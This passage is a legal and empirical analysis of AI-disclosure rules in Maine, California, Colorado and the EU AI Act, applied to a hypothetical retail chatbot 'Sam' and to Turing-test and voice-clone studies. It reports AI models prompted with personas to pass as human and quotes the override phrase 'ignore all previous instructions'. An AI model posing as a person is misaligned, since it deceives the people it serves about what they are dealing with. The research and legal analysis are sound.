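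Colorado replaced the reasonable-person test with a list of products. A company can check whether its product is on the list, but nobody can be sure what is obvious to a reasonable person until a judge has ruled. However, the list excludes ordinary retail bots, even if people mistake them for humans.

### Who has to prove what

The party with the burden of proof must convince the judge or regulator, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. In Maine, the state or a suing customer has to show that the retailer used Sam in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer. Under the AI Act, the burden falls on the provider. The European Commission expects a provider that relies on the exemption to "assess and demonstrate" that its system is obviously an AI. Colorado's 2024 clause did not assign the burden, but American courts usually require a party claiming a statutory exception to prove that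 it applies, so the company would probably have had to prove obviousness there too.

Suppose the retailer removes Sam's photograph and renames the bot "Store Assistant". Nobody has surveyed the customers, and two experts disagree about what they would think. The case fails in Maine because nobody has shown that the bot may mislead customers. The missing notice is still a breach in the EU, where the exemption applies only if the provider shows that the bot is obviously an AI, which it has not done.

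The two laws differ in more than the burden of proof, because a bot that doesn't mislead people may still leave them unsure, and so not be obvious. Suppose a survey of 100 shoppers finds that 8 take the Store Assistant for a person, 60 are sure it is software and 32 can't tell. Maine's law is about leading people "into believing" something false, and only 8 of them believe it. That falls in the disputed range between the 5 percent that sellers have usually got away with and the 15 percent at which they have lost cases. In the EU, the 32 undecided shoppers matter as well. A headcount doesn't settle what the average consumer would see, but a provider would struggle to argue that a bot is obvious when 40 people in 100 either got it wrong or couldn't tell. On this evidence the retailer might win in Maine and lose in the EU even if the burden of proof were the same in both.

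The designs also create different incentives before anyone complains. A retailer in Maine has little reason to find out how customers see its bot, since a bad result would be the best evidence against it. An EU provider that wants to omit the notice needs an assessment it can show to a regulator, so it does have a reason to find out. Since a notice costs almost nothing compared with such an assessment, most providers with any doubt will presumably give the notice.

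The main complaint against the EU's design is that it produces notices for people who already know they are dealing with an AI, and the more notices people see, the less they read them. Maine's rule requires a notice only where there is a false impression to correct, which probably makes it easier to defend against the American objection that the state is forcing companies to speak. Its weakness is that the company first judges whether its own bot is deceptive, and customers who never find out they were talking to a bot can't challenge that judgment.

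### How the Commission tests for obviousness

The European Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026 give providers a procedure for applying the exemption. The provider should identify who will encounter the system, decide how much an average member of that audience would notice, and then ask whether that person would have any real doubt about whether it is an AI.

**The audience** a provider must consider includes the people it is targeting and anyone else who could foreseeably come across the system, especially if the general public can easily reach it or it operates in a physical or virtual public space. Sam's retailer may sell mostly to hikers in their thirties, but anyone with a browser can open its chat window, including a twelve-year-old choosing a birthday present and a retired customer who has never knowingly used a chatbot.

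The knowledge and alertness a provider may expect from the average member of the audience depend on who is in it. The provider must expect less if the audience is likely to include minors, elderly people or people with disabilities, and may expect more if only trained professionals can use the system. The Commission also wants providers to consider digital and AI literacy, along with social, cultural and linguistic factors. For example, someone shopping in a third language may not notice a phrase that sounds mechanical to a native speaker.

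The Commission reads the exemption narrowly, limiting it to cases where there is "almost no doubt left" for an average person in the audience that they are dealing with an AI. Its reasons are that the exemption removes a protection people would otherwise have, and that avatars, anonymous online exchanges and systems that write as people do are making it harder to tell an AI from a human.

A product's features can make it more or less obvious that it is an AI. Visible mechanical parts make a robot more obvious, while a close resemblance to the living original makes it less so. For chat and voice, the guidelines mention speech and writing patterns, a robotic or natural tone, the design of the interface, and how far the system can personalise its replies. For example, a bot that remembers a customer's previous order and asks about it may seem more human.

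The Commission's examples show how narrow the remaining space is:

| Obvious, so no notice is due | Not obvious, so notice is due |
|---|---|
| Coding assistants available only to professional developers | Helpdesk chatbots whose replies users may take for human ones |
| Internal assistants for trained staff who know they are using AI | Realistic human avatars or voices in virtual reality |
| Diagnostic support tools used only by trained health professionals | Robotic pets that closely resemble and imitate real animals |
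| AI in home appliances, limited to operating the appliance | |
| Characters in single-player video games where no other person could be playing | |

Three of the five exempt products are closed to the public, and their users have training or relevant expertise. Anyone can use the dishwasher and the game, but in both cases the setting makes it clear that the user isn't dealing with a person. For the game, the Commission adds that the AI must be obvious to all users, including vulnerable ones. None of the five examples depends on users noticing small clues in how a bot writes.

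#### Why general awareness does not count

The Commission rejects the argument that everyone now knows about chatbots, because knowing that AI systems exist does not mean recognising one in a particular conversation. If a shopper knows that seven in ten support chats are with bots, there is still a three-in-ten chance, as far as the shopper can tell, that a new chat is with a human. That is far more doubt than "almost no doubt". General awareness would be enough only if nearly all such chats were automated and people knew it.

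Growing public awareness of bots may help the defence in a Maine court, though it does not help a provider under the EU guidelines. A shopper who suspects a bot has not been led to believe they are dealing with a human, so the number of people misled should gradually fall as awareness grows.

#### How vulnerable users nearly close the exemption

The Commission counts vulnerable people as part of the ordinary audience, which lowers how much the average person is assumed to notice. EU law on misleading selling instead treats them as a separate group. The Commission also says that a provider "cannot" rely on the exemption if its system is open to the general public and that public includes vulnerable people for whom it is less obvious that they are interacting with an AI.

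Nearly every public website has some visitors who are children or elderly. Read literally, this passage bases the test on something close to the least able foreseeable visitor instead of the average one, and exempts only closed professional tools and products where nobody could expect a human.

A provider could argue that the Commission's guidelines have made the test stricter than the one lawmakers passed. Article 50(1) refers to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, and the Commission itself wants the phrase read consistently with consumer law, where a practice that fools only less careful people is normally lawful. The Commission could reply that it also told readers to consider the aims of Article 50(1), and that under the AI Act's preamble, providers should take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability.

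Providers can dispute the Commission's guidelines because they are not binding. Only the CJEU can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act, and the Commission calls its text a first interpretation that it may amend or withdraw. National authorities will probably follow the guidelines in the meantime, since the Commission wrote the guidelines for them, so a provider that disagrees will probably have to make its case in court.

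EU consumer law may separately require a company to disclose its AI, even if the AI would be obvious to a reasonable person. Traders must describe the main characteristics of what they sell before the customer is bound by a contract. The European Commission thinks the AI may be such a characteristic of a subscription chatbot, an AI companion or a virtual coach.

### What counts as adequate notice

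Article 50 of the EU AI Act lets the provider choose how to tell people they are dealing with an AI, but the notice must be "clear and distinguishable" and appear no later than the start of the first interaction. The European Commission explains "clear" as noticeable, accessible and easy to understand, and "distinguishable" as easy to tell apart from everything around it. A clear notice can still fail the second condition, for instance if a retailer displays the chatbot notice "Sam is an AI" in the same grey type as the delivery times and the cookie policy.

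"First interaction" means the first for each person, so a notice shown to earlier customers doesn't count for new ones. The provider must also consider vulnerable users, even if it isn't targeting them. If children may use the system, the notice has to be child-friendly, and if people with disabilities may use it, the notice has to be in a form they can perceive. A blind shopper, for example, could miss a small "AI" badge in the corner of the window because their screen reader skips it.

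The Commission recommends combining methods, such as an opening message and a label that stays on the screen, and placing the notice near the box where people type. An email written by an AI agent could have an AI label at the top. Some methods are not enough by themselves, including watermarks that only a machine can read, disclosures that appear only in a web address, and notices buried under layers of menus. The guidelines also list human-like representations among the signals that may mislead users. Sam's photograph is therefore a problem even after the retailer adds a notice, because it contradicts the notice.

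The American statutes are much less specific. Maine and California require only that the notice be "clear and conspicuous", and Maine's section does not define the phrase or specify the notice's location or size. A retailer operating in both Maine and the EU would be sensible to follow the EU guidance in both places, since a notice that meets it would almost certainly satisfy Maine's law.

### Enforcement, injury and penalties

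Maine's section doesn't name an enforcer or a penalty, but the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act supplies both. The attorney general can ask a court for an injunction and, for an intentional violation, a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and doesn't need a victim to establish a breach. Buyers can also sue, but only if they have lost money or property. Someone who bought good boots at a fair price from a bot with a human name may have no such loss.

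SB 243 relies on users to enforce it by suing. A person who suffers an injury in fact can seek an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The fixed sum helps people whose loss is small or hard to measure, but they still have to show an injury. A user who paid for a monthly subscription because they believed they were talking to a person would have a better case than one who chatted for free and was only embarrassed.

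In the EU, regulators enforce the disclosure rules. Each member state designates market surveillance authorities, the bodies that police product rules. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, handles systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. These regulators can act on their own initiative or on a complaint. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain, including people who never used the system. The regulators don't have to find that the missing notice harmed anyone, because harm, like duration, intent and cooperation, affects only the size of the fine.

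The EU's disclosure duty for interactive systems had no grace period, so a chatbot launched years earlier had to comply on 2 August 2026. But providers of systems that generate images, video or text got until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to products already on the market.

| Law | When a notice is due | Who proves the disputed point | Who can act | Must someone be injured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
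| Maine, § 1500-DD | The bot may mislead a reasonable consumer | The state or the buyer | Attorney general and buyers | Only in a buyer's suit |
| California, SB 243 (adult users) | A reasonable person would be misled | The user who sues | Users | Yes |
| EU, Article 50(1) | Always, unless the AI is obvious | The provider | Regulators, including on a complaint | No |
| Colorado, SB 24-205 | Always, unless the AI is obvious | Probably the company | Nobody in practice | No |

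Colorado's new chatbot law may carry heavier penalties. The April version of the Colorado General Assembly's bill set a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, up from $1,000 when the sponsors introduced it, and counted each unlawful output separately. At that rate, a conversation with forty replies and no disclosure could cost an operator $200,000. The details of enforcement were still unsettled in the autumn. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a hearing for 26 October on rules for this act and for the law on automated decisions. The department said that the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this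 promise isn't binding and that the department had not defined "egregious" or "intentional". The Chamber is right that a company can't plan around a statement of intent, though it also has an obvious interest in delay.

### Sam under each design

Sam fails under both legal designs as the retailer first built it, with a human name, a smiling photograph and no notice. In Maine, the photograph is good evidence that the retailer used the bot in a way that may mislead, and a reasonable consumer has no duty to be suspicious of it. In the EU, the provider cannot seriously claim that Sam is obviously an AI, because it is a helpdesk chatbot open to the public and its profile picture shows a person.

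California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, doesn't cover Sam, the retailer's shopping bot, because the law excludes bots that businesses use for customer service. Colorado's 2024 clause would have covered Sam, and the retailer would have lost under it too, but the state's replacement laws don't cover shopping bots. The retailer could therefore run the same deceptive bot in Denver without breaching an AI disclosure statute, although the general ban on deceptive practices would still apply.

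The "Store Assistant" version, with no photograph and no human name, is the doubtful case. The Maine attorney general would need evidence that reasonable shoppers still take it for a person, and might not think the case worth the cost of a survey. In the EU, a provider that gives no notice is still in breach, because "assistant" is ambiguous, the audience is the general public, and nothing about the setting rules out a human.

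Suppose the retailer calls the chatbot "BootBot" and gives it a drawing of a robot. Maine's disclosure duty almost certainly wouldn't apply, since the name and picture both suggest a machine. In the EU, the provider would now have a reasonable argument that it need not disclose, because an average adult would have little doubt that BootBot is an AI. But it would still have to show that the children and elderly customers among its visitors would also realize this, and wouldn't think a human employee was typing the replies. Adding "I'm an AI" to BootBot's greeting would be much easier than proving that.

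## Whether people can tell an AI from a human

A company that wants to show its bot is obviously an AI needs to know how often people recognise one. Researchers usually measure this with a version of the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to judge whether a machine can think. A human judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer, then decides which is the person.

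Judges can mistake an AI for a human or a human for an AI. The misidentification rate is the share of people dealing with an AI who take it for a human. Taking a human for an AI is called a false alarm. Researchers need to count both mistakes, because a judge who calls everyone human raises no false alarms but misses every AI.

Turing's original format has three parties (the judge and two hidden contestants) and produces a different measure, the win rate, which is how often judges pick the AI rather than the real person as the human. A win rate of 50 percent means that the judges did no better than chance. A higher rate means that they picked the AI as the human more often than they picked the person. Every win is also a false alarm, because the judge has mistaken a real person for a machine.

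### Five minutes of typing

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports the best-known recent experiment of this kind. The final results appeared in 2026 as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Judges had five minutes to message a person and an AI on a split screen before deciding which was the person. The final analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

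The AIs were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. The study included ELIZA to check that judges could spot a weak chatbot.

| AI | Win rate, students | Win rate, Prolific | Win rate, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
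| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Each judge had to pick one of two conversation partners as the human, even if the judge doubted both. The 73 percent therefore does not measure the share of people who would mistake GPT-4.5 for a human if they met it alone.

#### What the persona changed

Every language model received an instruction to convince the judge that it was human, along with some recent news and information about the game. Some also received the persona of a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4.5 won twice as often with this persona as without it. Without the persona, it did not do significantly better than a program from the 1960s.

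In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how. If so, the instructions a company writes for its bot may matter as much as the model it buys.

GPT-4o probably scored low more because it lacked a persona than because the model is weak. In an earlier two-party test, where both models had a persona and each judge talked to only one contestant, judges took GPT-4o for a human 77 percent of the time and the older GPT-4 54 percent of the time. Those figures are true misidentification rates, but the format is easier for the AI because the judge has no real person to compare it with.

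A much larger two-party test, the online game "Human or Not?", gave a lower figure. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 million people played it in its first month, chatting for two minutes with a stranger who might be a bot. Players correctly identified bots 60 percent of the time, a misidentification rate of 40 percent. The designers gave their bots backstories, slang and deliberate mistakes, and some bots left mid-chat.

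#### What the judges asked

Judges in the San Diego experiment made small talk in 61 percent of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent of games, and in 19 percent they simply asked whether the other party was human.

Popular questions, such as those about the weather or human experiences, were among the least effective, perhaps because the models' training text contains so many descriptions of being in love or standing in the wind. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", a command such as "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to override the developer's instructions. Jones and Bergen caution that the judges who thought of these tricks may simply have been better judges.

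Judges' reasons also help explain why ELIZA won almost a quarter of its games. Some picked it as the human because it did not behave like an AI, and one wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". People seem to compare strangers with the polite, well-informed chatbot they imagine. A witness's ignorance was one of the better clues, and verdicts that relied on it tended to be correct.

### Removing the time limit

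Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues got nearly the opposite result in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2026). They ran 37 three-party games with OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Each judge could continue for as long as they liked, and the average game took about 14 minutes. Thirty-six of the 37 judges identified the computer correctly, so the AI's win rate was just under 3 percent.

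The same researchers also ran Turing's original parlour game, in which a judge has to tell a man pretending to be a woman from a real woman. Only 16 of 37 judges got that right. Telling two strangers apart by questioning them in text was therefore not easy in general, and the judges' success at identifying the computer was specific to that computer.

Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short time limits produced the earlier successes. Under time pressure judges may settle for simple questions, and a chatbot that writes long answers uses up minutes in which the judge could have asked something harder. The suggestion is reasonable, but three other findings count against it:

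- Jones and Bergen repeated their test with a fixed 15 minutes, 205 new judges and nearly three times as many messages per game. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had withdrawn it, won 59 percent of its games with the persona. LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56 percent, the same as before, and ELIZA fell to 17 percent.
- In the New Zealand data, the length of a game had no significant effect on whether the judge was right, though an experiment in which only one judge misidentified the computer could hardly have revealed one.
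- Judges in another small experiment, which Temtsin and colleagues describe, had only seven minutes each and still caught ChatGPT-4 in nine games out of ten.

The instructions seem a better explanation. The New Zealand prompt instructed GPT-4-Turbo to act as a student at the university, answer formally in at most two sentences, rarely ask questions back, and make frequent grammatical errors. That is an odd way for a student to chat. The San Diego persona was casual and used slang, which is closer to how people type to strangers.

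The judges' circumstances differed too. The New Zealand judges rehearsed beforehand, sat in a supervised room and played one game each, whereas the San Diego judges took part online and played four. The San Diego judges could also ask a supposed fellow student about campus life. Local knowledge seems to help, since these undergraduates did better than the Prolific judges against every AI in the table. They still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over their real fellow students 69 percent of the time.

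#### A newer model with no time limit

A Finnish experiment from May 2026 comes close to separating these explanations because it combined a newer model with unlimited time. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran 36 games in Finnish, each lasting 30 to 100 minutes. The judge typed a question and saw answers from a person and from ChatGPT 5.2 side by side. At the researchers' request, the model had written its own persona, a young Finn who types quickly on a phone and sometimes forgets things.

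Even with unlimited time, only 47 percent of the judges were right at the end, while 44 percent were wrong and 8 percent were undecided. Because there were so few games, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way, but that still rules out accuracy close to the 97 percent in New Zealand.

Segersven and Henttonen had instead expected Finnish to expose the model, because its training data contain relatively little Finnish and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written standard. But in 23 rounds a judge cited colloquial language as a sign of a human, and only two of those verdicts were correct. Judges did better when they probed for known limits of language models or asked about personal memories and tastes.

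The design helped the model. ChatGPT was told how long the human's answer was and asked for something similar, so judges could not use length as a clue. Judges also saw both answers at once, which hid any difference in typing speed. A company that wanted its bot to pass as human could easily hide its speed by adding a delay, as Jones and Bergen did.

GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are several generations behind the best systems of December 2026, and newer models have also overtaken ChatGPT 5.2. The figures therefore probably underestimate how well a current model could pass as human with a good persona. Judges may also have learned more about AI since these tests, though the Finnish judges' trust in slang suggests that such knowledge goes out of date quickly.

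### Group discussions

People on social media often read conversations without joining them, so they can't ask questions. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed people a Reddit post with two sets of comments, one from the real discussion and one generated entirely by an AI. The 203 people who passed the attention checks made 1,205 comparisons and took the AI discussion for the real one 39 percent of the time.

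People picked discussions by Meta's Llama 3 70B, the smaller and more casual model, 44 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for GPT-4o. Both models were told only to behave like Reddit users and were given no particular characters to play, so someone with a carefully written set of personas might do much better than the 39 percent average.

Accuracy was highest for discussions with eight comments and fell back towards chance for those with 16, perhaps because readers got tired. The most successful readers said that the AI comments lacked sarcasm and humour, or sounded too formal. Several complained that the AI wrote too much, even though the researchers had told it to match the word counts of the real comments.

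Di Maio and colleagues ran a live test in which 17 people and 19 language models met in chat rooms of four for three minutes. Nobody knew how many of the others were human, which is closer to a real group chat than a test that guarantees exactly one. People sometimes took models for humans, but the experiment was too small to estimate reliably how often this happens.

### Voices

People judging whether a voice is synthetic can listen to its breathing, rhythm and tone as well as the words. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) copied the voices of 220 people using a commercial service from ElevenLabs. They played single clips, half of them real, to 300 listeners. The listeners recognised 60.8 percent of the clones as AI and 67.4 percent of the real voices as human. They did somewhat better with longer clips and with unscripted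 speech.

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran a public listening game with the same procedure as a 2021 game and collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people. Listeners caught about as many fakes as in the 2021 game, but the share of real speech they judged to be fake rose from 27 to 36 percent.

| Study | AI taken for human | Human taken for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, voice clones | 39% | 33% |
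| Müller and Choong, 2021 game | 27% | 27% |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 game | 29% | 36% |
| Müller and Choong, commercial voices only, 2026 | 39% | (same real voices) |

Listeners became worse at telling fake speech from real speech between 2021 and 2026. In 2021 they called 73 percent of fakes and 27 percent of real clips fake, a gap of 46 points. By 2026 the gap was 35 points. Müller and Choong conclude that listeners are no worse at hearing the flaws in fake speech but have become more suspicious of everything. Suspicion alone can't explain the change, because more suspicious listeners would also have caught more fakes. Part of the change may be due to the later game taking some of its real recordings from collections published after 2021.

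False alarms matter more when most callers are human. Suppose that 10 callers in every 100 use a cloned voice. At the rates that Barrington and colleagues found, a listener would identify six of the clones but would also suspect 29 of the 90 real people, so only about one suspicion in six would be correct.

#### Spoken conversations

Speech systems can produce a convincing sentence more easily than a convincing conversation. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded volunteers talking with nine speech systems, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for 20 to 60 seconds. They played these recordings and some dialogues between humans to 397 people. Listeners mistook the AI speaker for a human between 7 and 31 percent of the time, depending on the system. They mistook human speakers for AI 13 percent of the time in English dialogues and 30 percent of the time in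 Chinese ones.

The AIs did badly even though the researchers had given many of them a role, such as a friend back from holiday, discarded recordings in which a system revealed what it was, and evened out the pauses between speakers. The systems' words made sense, but their rhythm was too regular, and they rarely said "um" or took an audible breath. Scripted dialogues that the researchers produced with text-to-speech software fooled listeners more often than most of the conversational systems did.

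The researchers had collected these judgments by September 2025, so the systems are more than a year out of date. Missing breaths and pauses also seem fairly easy to fix, and Google's Duplex already paused and said "um" in 2018. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes a much smaller experiment with 22 listeners and 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls. The listeners relied on hesitations and emotional tone and scored below chance, mistaking some AI voices for human and some human voices for AI.

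In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026), listeners heard two agents speak the same line. Some chose the agent that sounded more like a real person, and others chose the one they would prefer to talk to. The two groups' choices differed, so a company may not need the most human-sounding voice to please its callers. This comparison does not show how many callers would think either agent was a person.

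#### Whether experience helps

Knowing about AI gives people at most a modest advantage. In the San Diego experiments, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted who judged well. But Li and colleagues found that the people most familiar with AI were 79 percent accurate, compared with 64 percent for the least familiar. In Müller and Choong's game, people who rated themselves computer experts scored about four points higher than everyone else.

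Practice also helped a little. Players of that game were right 67 percent of the time in their first five rounds and 71 percent after more than 15. But the game told them the answer after every clip, which a company that hides its bot would not do. These results also come from general samples of adults who agreed to take part in research. Children, older people and people with cognitive impairments may do worse.

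### Video

Results for video vary widely with the material. Barrington and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which people did only slightly better than chance with clips of people talking, and a large study in which they were right about political speeches at least 80 percent of the time. Viewers already know how a famous politician looks and sounds, so the higher figure probably doesn't apply to a stranger on a helpdesk. A review that Müller and Choong cite found an average accuracy of 55.5 percent across 56 studies of images, sound, video and text, with 86,155 participants.

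Those video experiments used recordings. In a live video call, a viewer could ask the other person to turn sideways or hold something up, but could not replay a suspicious moment. Live fakes sometimes succeed. One finance worker paid $25 million after a video call with a fake version of the company's chief financial officer. But nobody can tell from a successful fraud how many similar attempts failed, so the misidentification rate for live video remains largely unknown.

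### People who are not looking for an AI

Almost everyone in these experiments knew that an AI might be present and was trying to detect it, whereas a customer asking about a delivery date is not. Typing nonsense to see what happens was one of the best strategies in San Diego, but no ordinary shopper does that to Sam. Undisclosed bots therefore probably pass more often in daily life than in a laboratory, if their personas are equally good. People probably also mistake humans for AIs less often in daily life, because an experiment invites suspicion. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) makes a similar argument about fake speech, that laboratory studies overestimate people's ability to detect it because they isolate the voice from everything else people respond to in a conversation.

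Few experiments have tested people without warning them that they might encounter an AI, and some of those did not ask whether people suspected one. In a second study by Barrington and colleagues, 304 listeners who did not know that any of the voices were artificial heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was its clone, the typical listener said "same person" for 83 percent of pairs, compared with 11 percent when the clips came from two different people with similar voices. The listeners thus usually accepted a clone as the person it imitated, but the researchers never asked them whether a voice might be synthetic.

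Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, also didn't tell listeners at first that some voices were artificial. The listeners rated how trustworthy and dominant each voice sounded, and rated some of the AI voices as more trustworthy than the human ones. The researchers then told them that some voices were artificial and asked which. Even with that warning, listeners found it hard to tell clones from real people.

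One experiment on text points strongly the other way. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 509 people discussed a policy issue with a chatbot that carried no AI label. Afterwards, 98 percent said they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and almost 30 percent wrongly remembered seeing a label. Listing "AI chatbot" among the possible answers may have raised the 98 percent figure, but the result is too lopsided to dismiss. It shows that people do not automatically assume an unlabelled chatbot is human.

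The setting probably explains most of the difference. People who open a chat window inside an online survey have good reason to expect software. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) argues that such clues are disappearing. People used to meet AI mainly on a dedicated website or through a device they had bought for it, but companies now build it into phone lines and messaging services where people are used to dealing with humans. A phone call also has no screen on which to show a label.

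ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes an Australian case from May 2026, in which an AI voice calling itself Daniel made a sales call about property to a radio host in Brisbane. The host took several minutes to realise that Daniel was not a person. This is a single anecdote, and it concerns someone who did eventually notice.

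Surveys also miss people who were completely fooled by a bot, because they have no doubt to remember. Doubt is still common. *RealityTest* (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 503 people in the UK, and 301 could recall a time when they had been unsure whether they were dealing with an AI or a human.

#### False alarms in daily life

The best evidence on false alarms outside the laboratory comes from a crisis helpline in India, where trained human counsellors reply to people over WhatsApp. Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Are you an AI?*, used a language model to search 75,777 of these conversations for signs that the client suspected an AI. They found such signs in 1,157 conversations, or 1.5 percent. The monthly share rose from 0.8 percent in June 2024 to 2.6 percent in March 2025.

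These rates are far below the 33 or 36 percent in the voice experiments, partly because they count only people who voiced their suspicion. Nobody had asked the clients for a judgment, and someone in distress may not stop to raise the matter. Some clients may also have been reacting to the automated messages that open many of the chats, in which case their suspicion was correct. These explanations account less well for the increase over ten months, which is consistent with the growing distrust of real voices in Müller and Choong's game.

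Clients tended to become suspicious when a counsellor did not answer a question directly, repeated phrases or sounded impersonal. Slow replies also made some clients suspicious, although software usually answers faster than people do. Shah and colleagues point out that counsellors may write this way because they are handling several chats at once or following a standard script. Many customer-service employees work under the same conditions, so shoppers may well mistake some of them for bots.

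## Applying the legal test to the detection evidence

A lawyer suing Sam's retailer couldn't prove deception just by citing the well-known experiment in which judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time. Courts have ruled against sellers who misled 15 percent of their audience, but the 73 percent is a win rate, not the share of customers who would take the bot for a human. Some undisclosed bots may still be deceptive, but these two figures don't prove it.

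### What a win rate leaves out

The judges in Jones and Bergen's experiment had to choose between an AI and a person, so guessing would have produced a win rate of 50 percent. Sam's customers have nobody to compare Sam with and don't have to choose.

Subtracting the 50 percent still doesn't show how many people GPT-4.5 would fool on its own. Suppose that 100 judges would all have suspected it if they had met it alone. Still, 73 of them might have picked it as the likelier human over a person who typed even more stiffly. Now suppose that all 100 would have thought it was human, but 27 found the real person slightly more convincing. The win rate is 73 percent in both cases, although in a shop the bot would have fooled nobody in the first case and everybody in the second.

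A low win rate can mislead in the opposite direction, because a bot could lose most of its games and still leave most people in doubt. Without a persona, GPT-4.5 won 36 percent of its games. Suppose that some judges were certain which player was the AI and the rest guessed at random. Guessers would mistake the AI for the human half the time, so a 36 percent win rate would mean that 72 percent of judges were guessing and only 28 percent knew. This is a rough model, since real judges also have hunches, but the possibility it shows is a problem for a company that claims its bot is obviously an AI.

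Applying the legal test requires a more direct measure, in which people meet an AI without warning and then say what they think it was. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*. They put 786 people into online groups of three for a writing task, an ethical dilemma or a survival puzzle, and didn't tell them that some of their teammates were AI agents. Afterwards each person labelled both teammates as human, AI or "not sure".

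| Actual teammate | Labelled human | Labelled AI | "Not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (685 judgments) | 52% | 32% | 16% |
| Human (887 judgments) | 56% | 28% | 17% |

The 52 percent is a true misidentification rate, but the setting made the AI easier to mistake for a human. People who sign up for a team exercise have good reason to expect human teammates, and customers who open a chat window on a shop's website may not have as good a reason to expect a person.

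### A thousand customers

Suppose that 1,000 people chat with Sam in a week and see no AI notice. Nobody has measured how many of them would take Sam for a person, so the rates in this example are assumptions:

- **2 percent** comes from the persuasion experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, where 98 percent of the people who saw no label knew they had talked to a chatbot. The others answered "a human" or "not sure", so 2 percent is the most that the unlabelled bot can have misled.
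- **20 percent** is a middle value that stands for a shop where most people see through Sam. It falls within the range of 7 to 31 percent that Li and colleagues found for spoken AI systems, but no experiment on customer service supports it.
- **50 percent** is the figure from Yan and colleagues' experiment, rounded down.

| Assumed rate | Customers Sam misleads | Compared with the US cases | EU obviousness exemption |
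|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | Within the 2–4% that the FTC found too small in *Bristol-Myers* | Arguable |
| 20% | 200 | Above the 15% in *Firestone* and *Novartis*, below the 23% in *McNeilab* | Very unlikely |
| 50% | 500 | Above every share in the cases discussed earlier | Unavailable |

If 2 percent of customers were misled, the retailer would probably win in the United States. The American test depends on the share of customers misled, not the number, so a national chain with a million chats a year could mislead 20,000 people and still win.

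At 20 percent, either side could win. The FTC's lawyers could point out that Firestone lost its case with a smaller share. The retailer could reply that the agency has grown more demanding since then, and that 20 percent is the bottom of the range the two dissenting commissioners suggested in 1983.

If 50 percent of customers mistook the AI for a human, the retailer could no longer argue that too few were misled. It would have to argue that those customers were careless or that the mistake made no difference to what they bought.

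The EU exemption has no fixed percentage, and customers who are unsure count against the provider, as do those who mistake the AI for a person. If Sam's 1,000 customers answered as Yan and colleagues' participants did, about 520 would take Sam for a person and another 160 would be unsure. Only roughly 320 would recognise the AI, which falls far short of the "almost no doubt" that the European Commission expects. Even if only 2 percent failed to recognise it, having vulnerable users among them could rule out the exemption.

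### The same model on both sides of the line

The difference between 2 and 50 percent does not come from newer models being harder to recognise. The bot in the persuasion experiment ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, which is much newer than GPT-4.5, and almost everybody recognised it. The researchers told it to act as a political canvasser and hide its aim of persuading people, but they did not tell it to pose as a human. It wrote polished, fact-filled arguments, which they think gave it away.

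In Jones and Bergen's experiment, GPT-4.5 played a persona who kept most replies under five words, left out full stops and didn't pretend to know much about the world. The model's win rate doubled with this persona. That doesn't show how many shoppers a persona would fool, but it is strong evidence that a company could make a bot much more convincing by rewriting its instructions.

Sam couldn't fully use the same trick of giving short answers and professing ignorance, because a shop assistant has to explain refund policies and know about the boots on sale. But human customer service agents also write long, correct and slightly scripted answers, so customers may not treat that style as a sign of software, although people do when they chat for fun.

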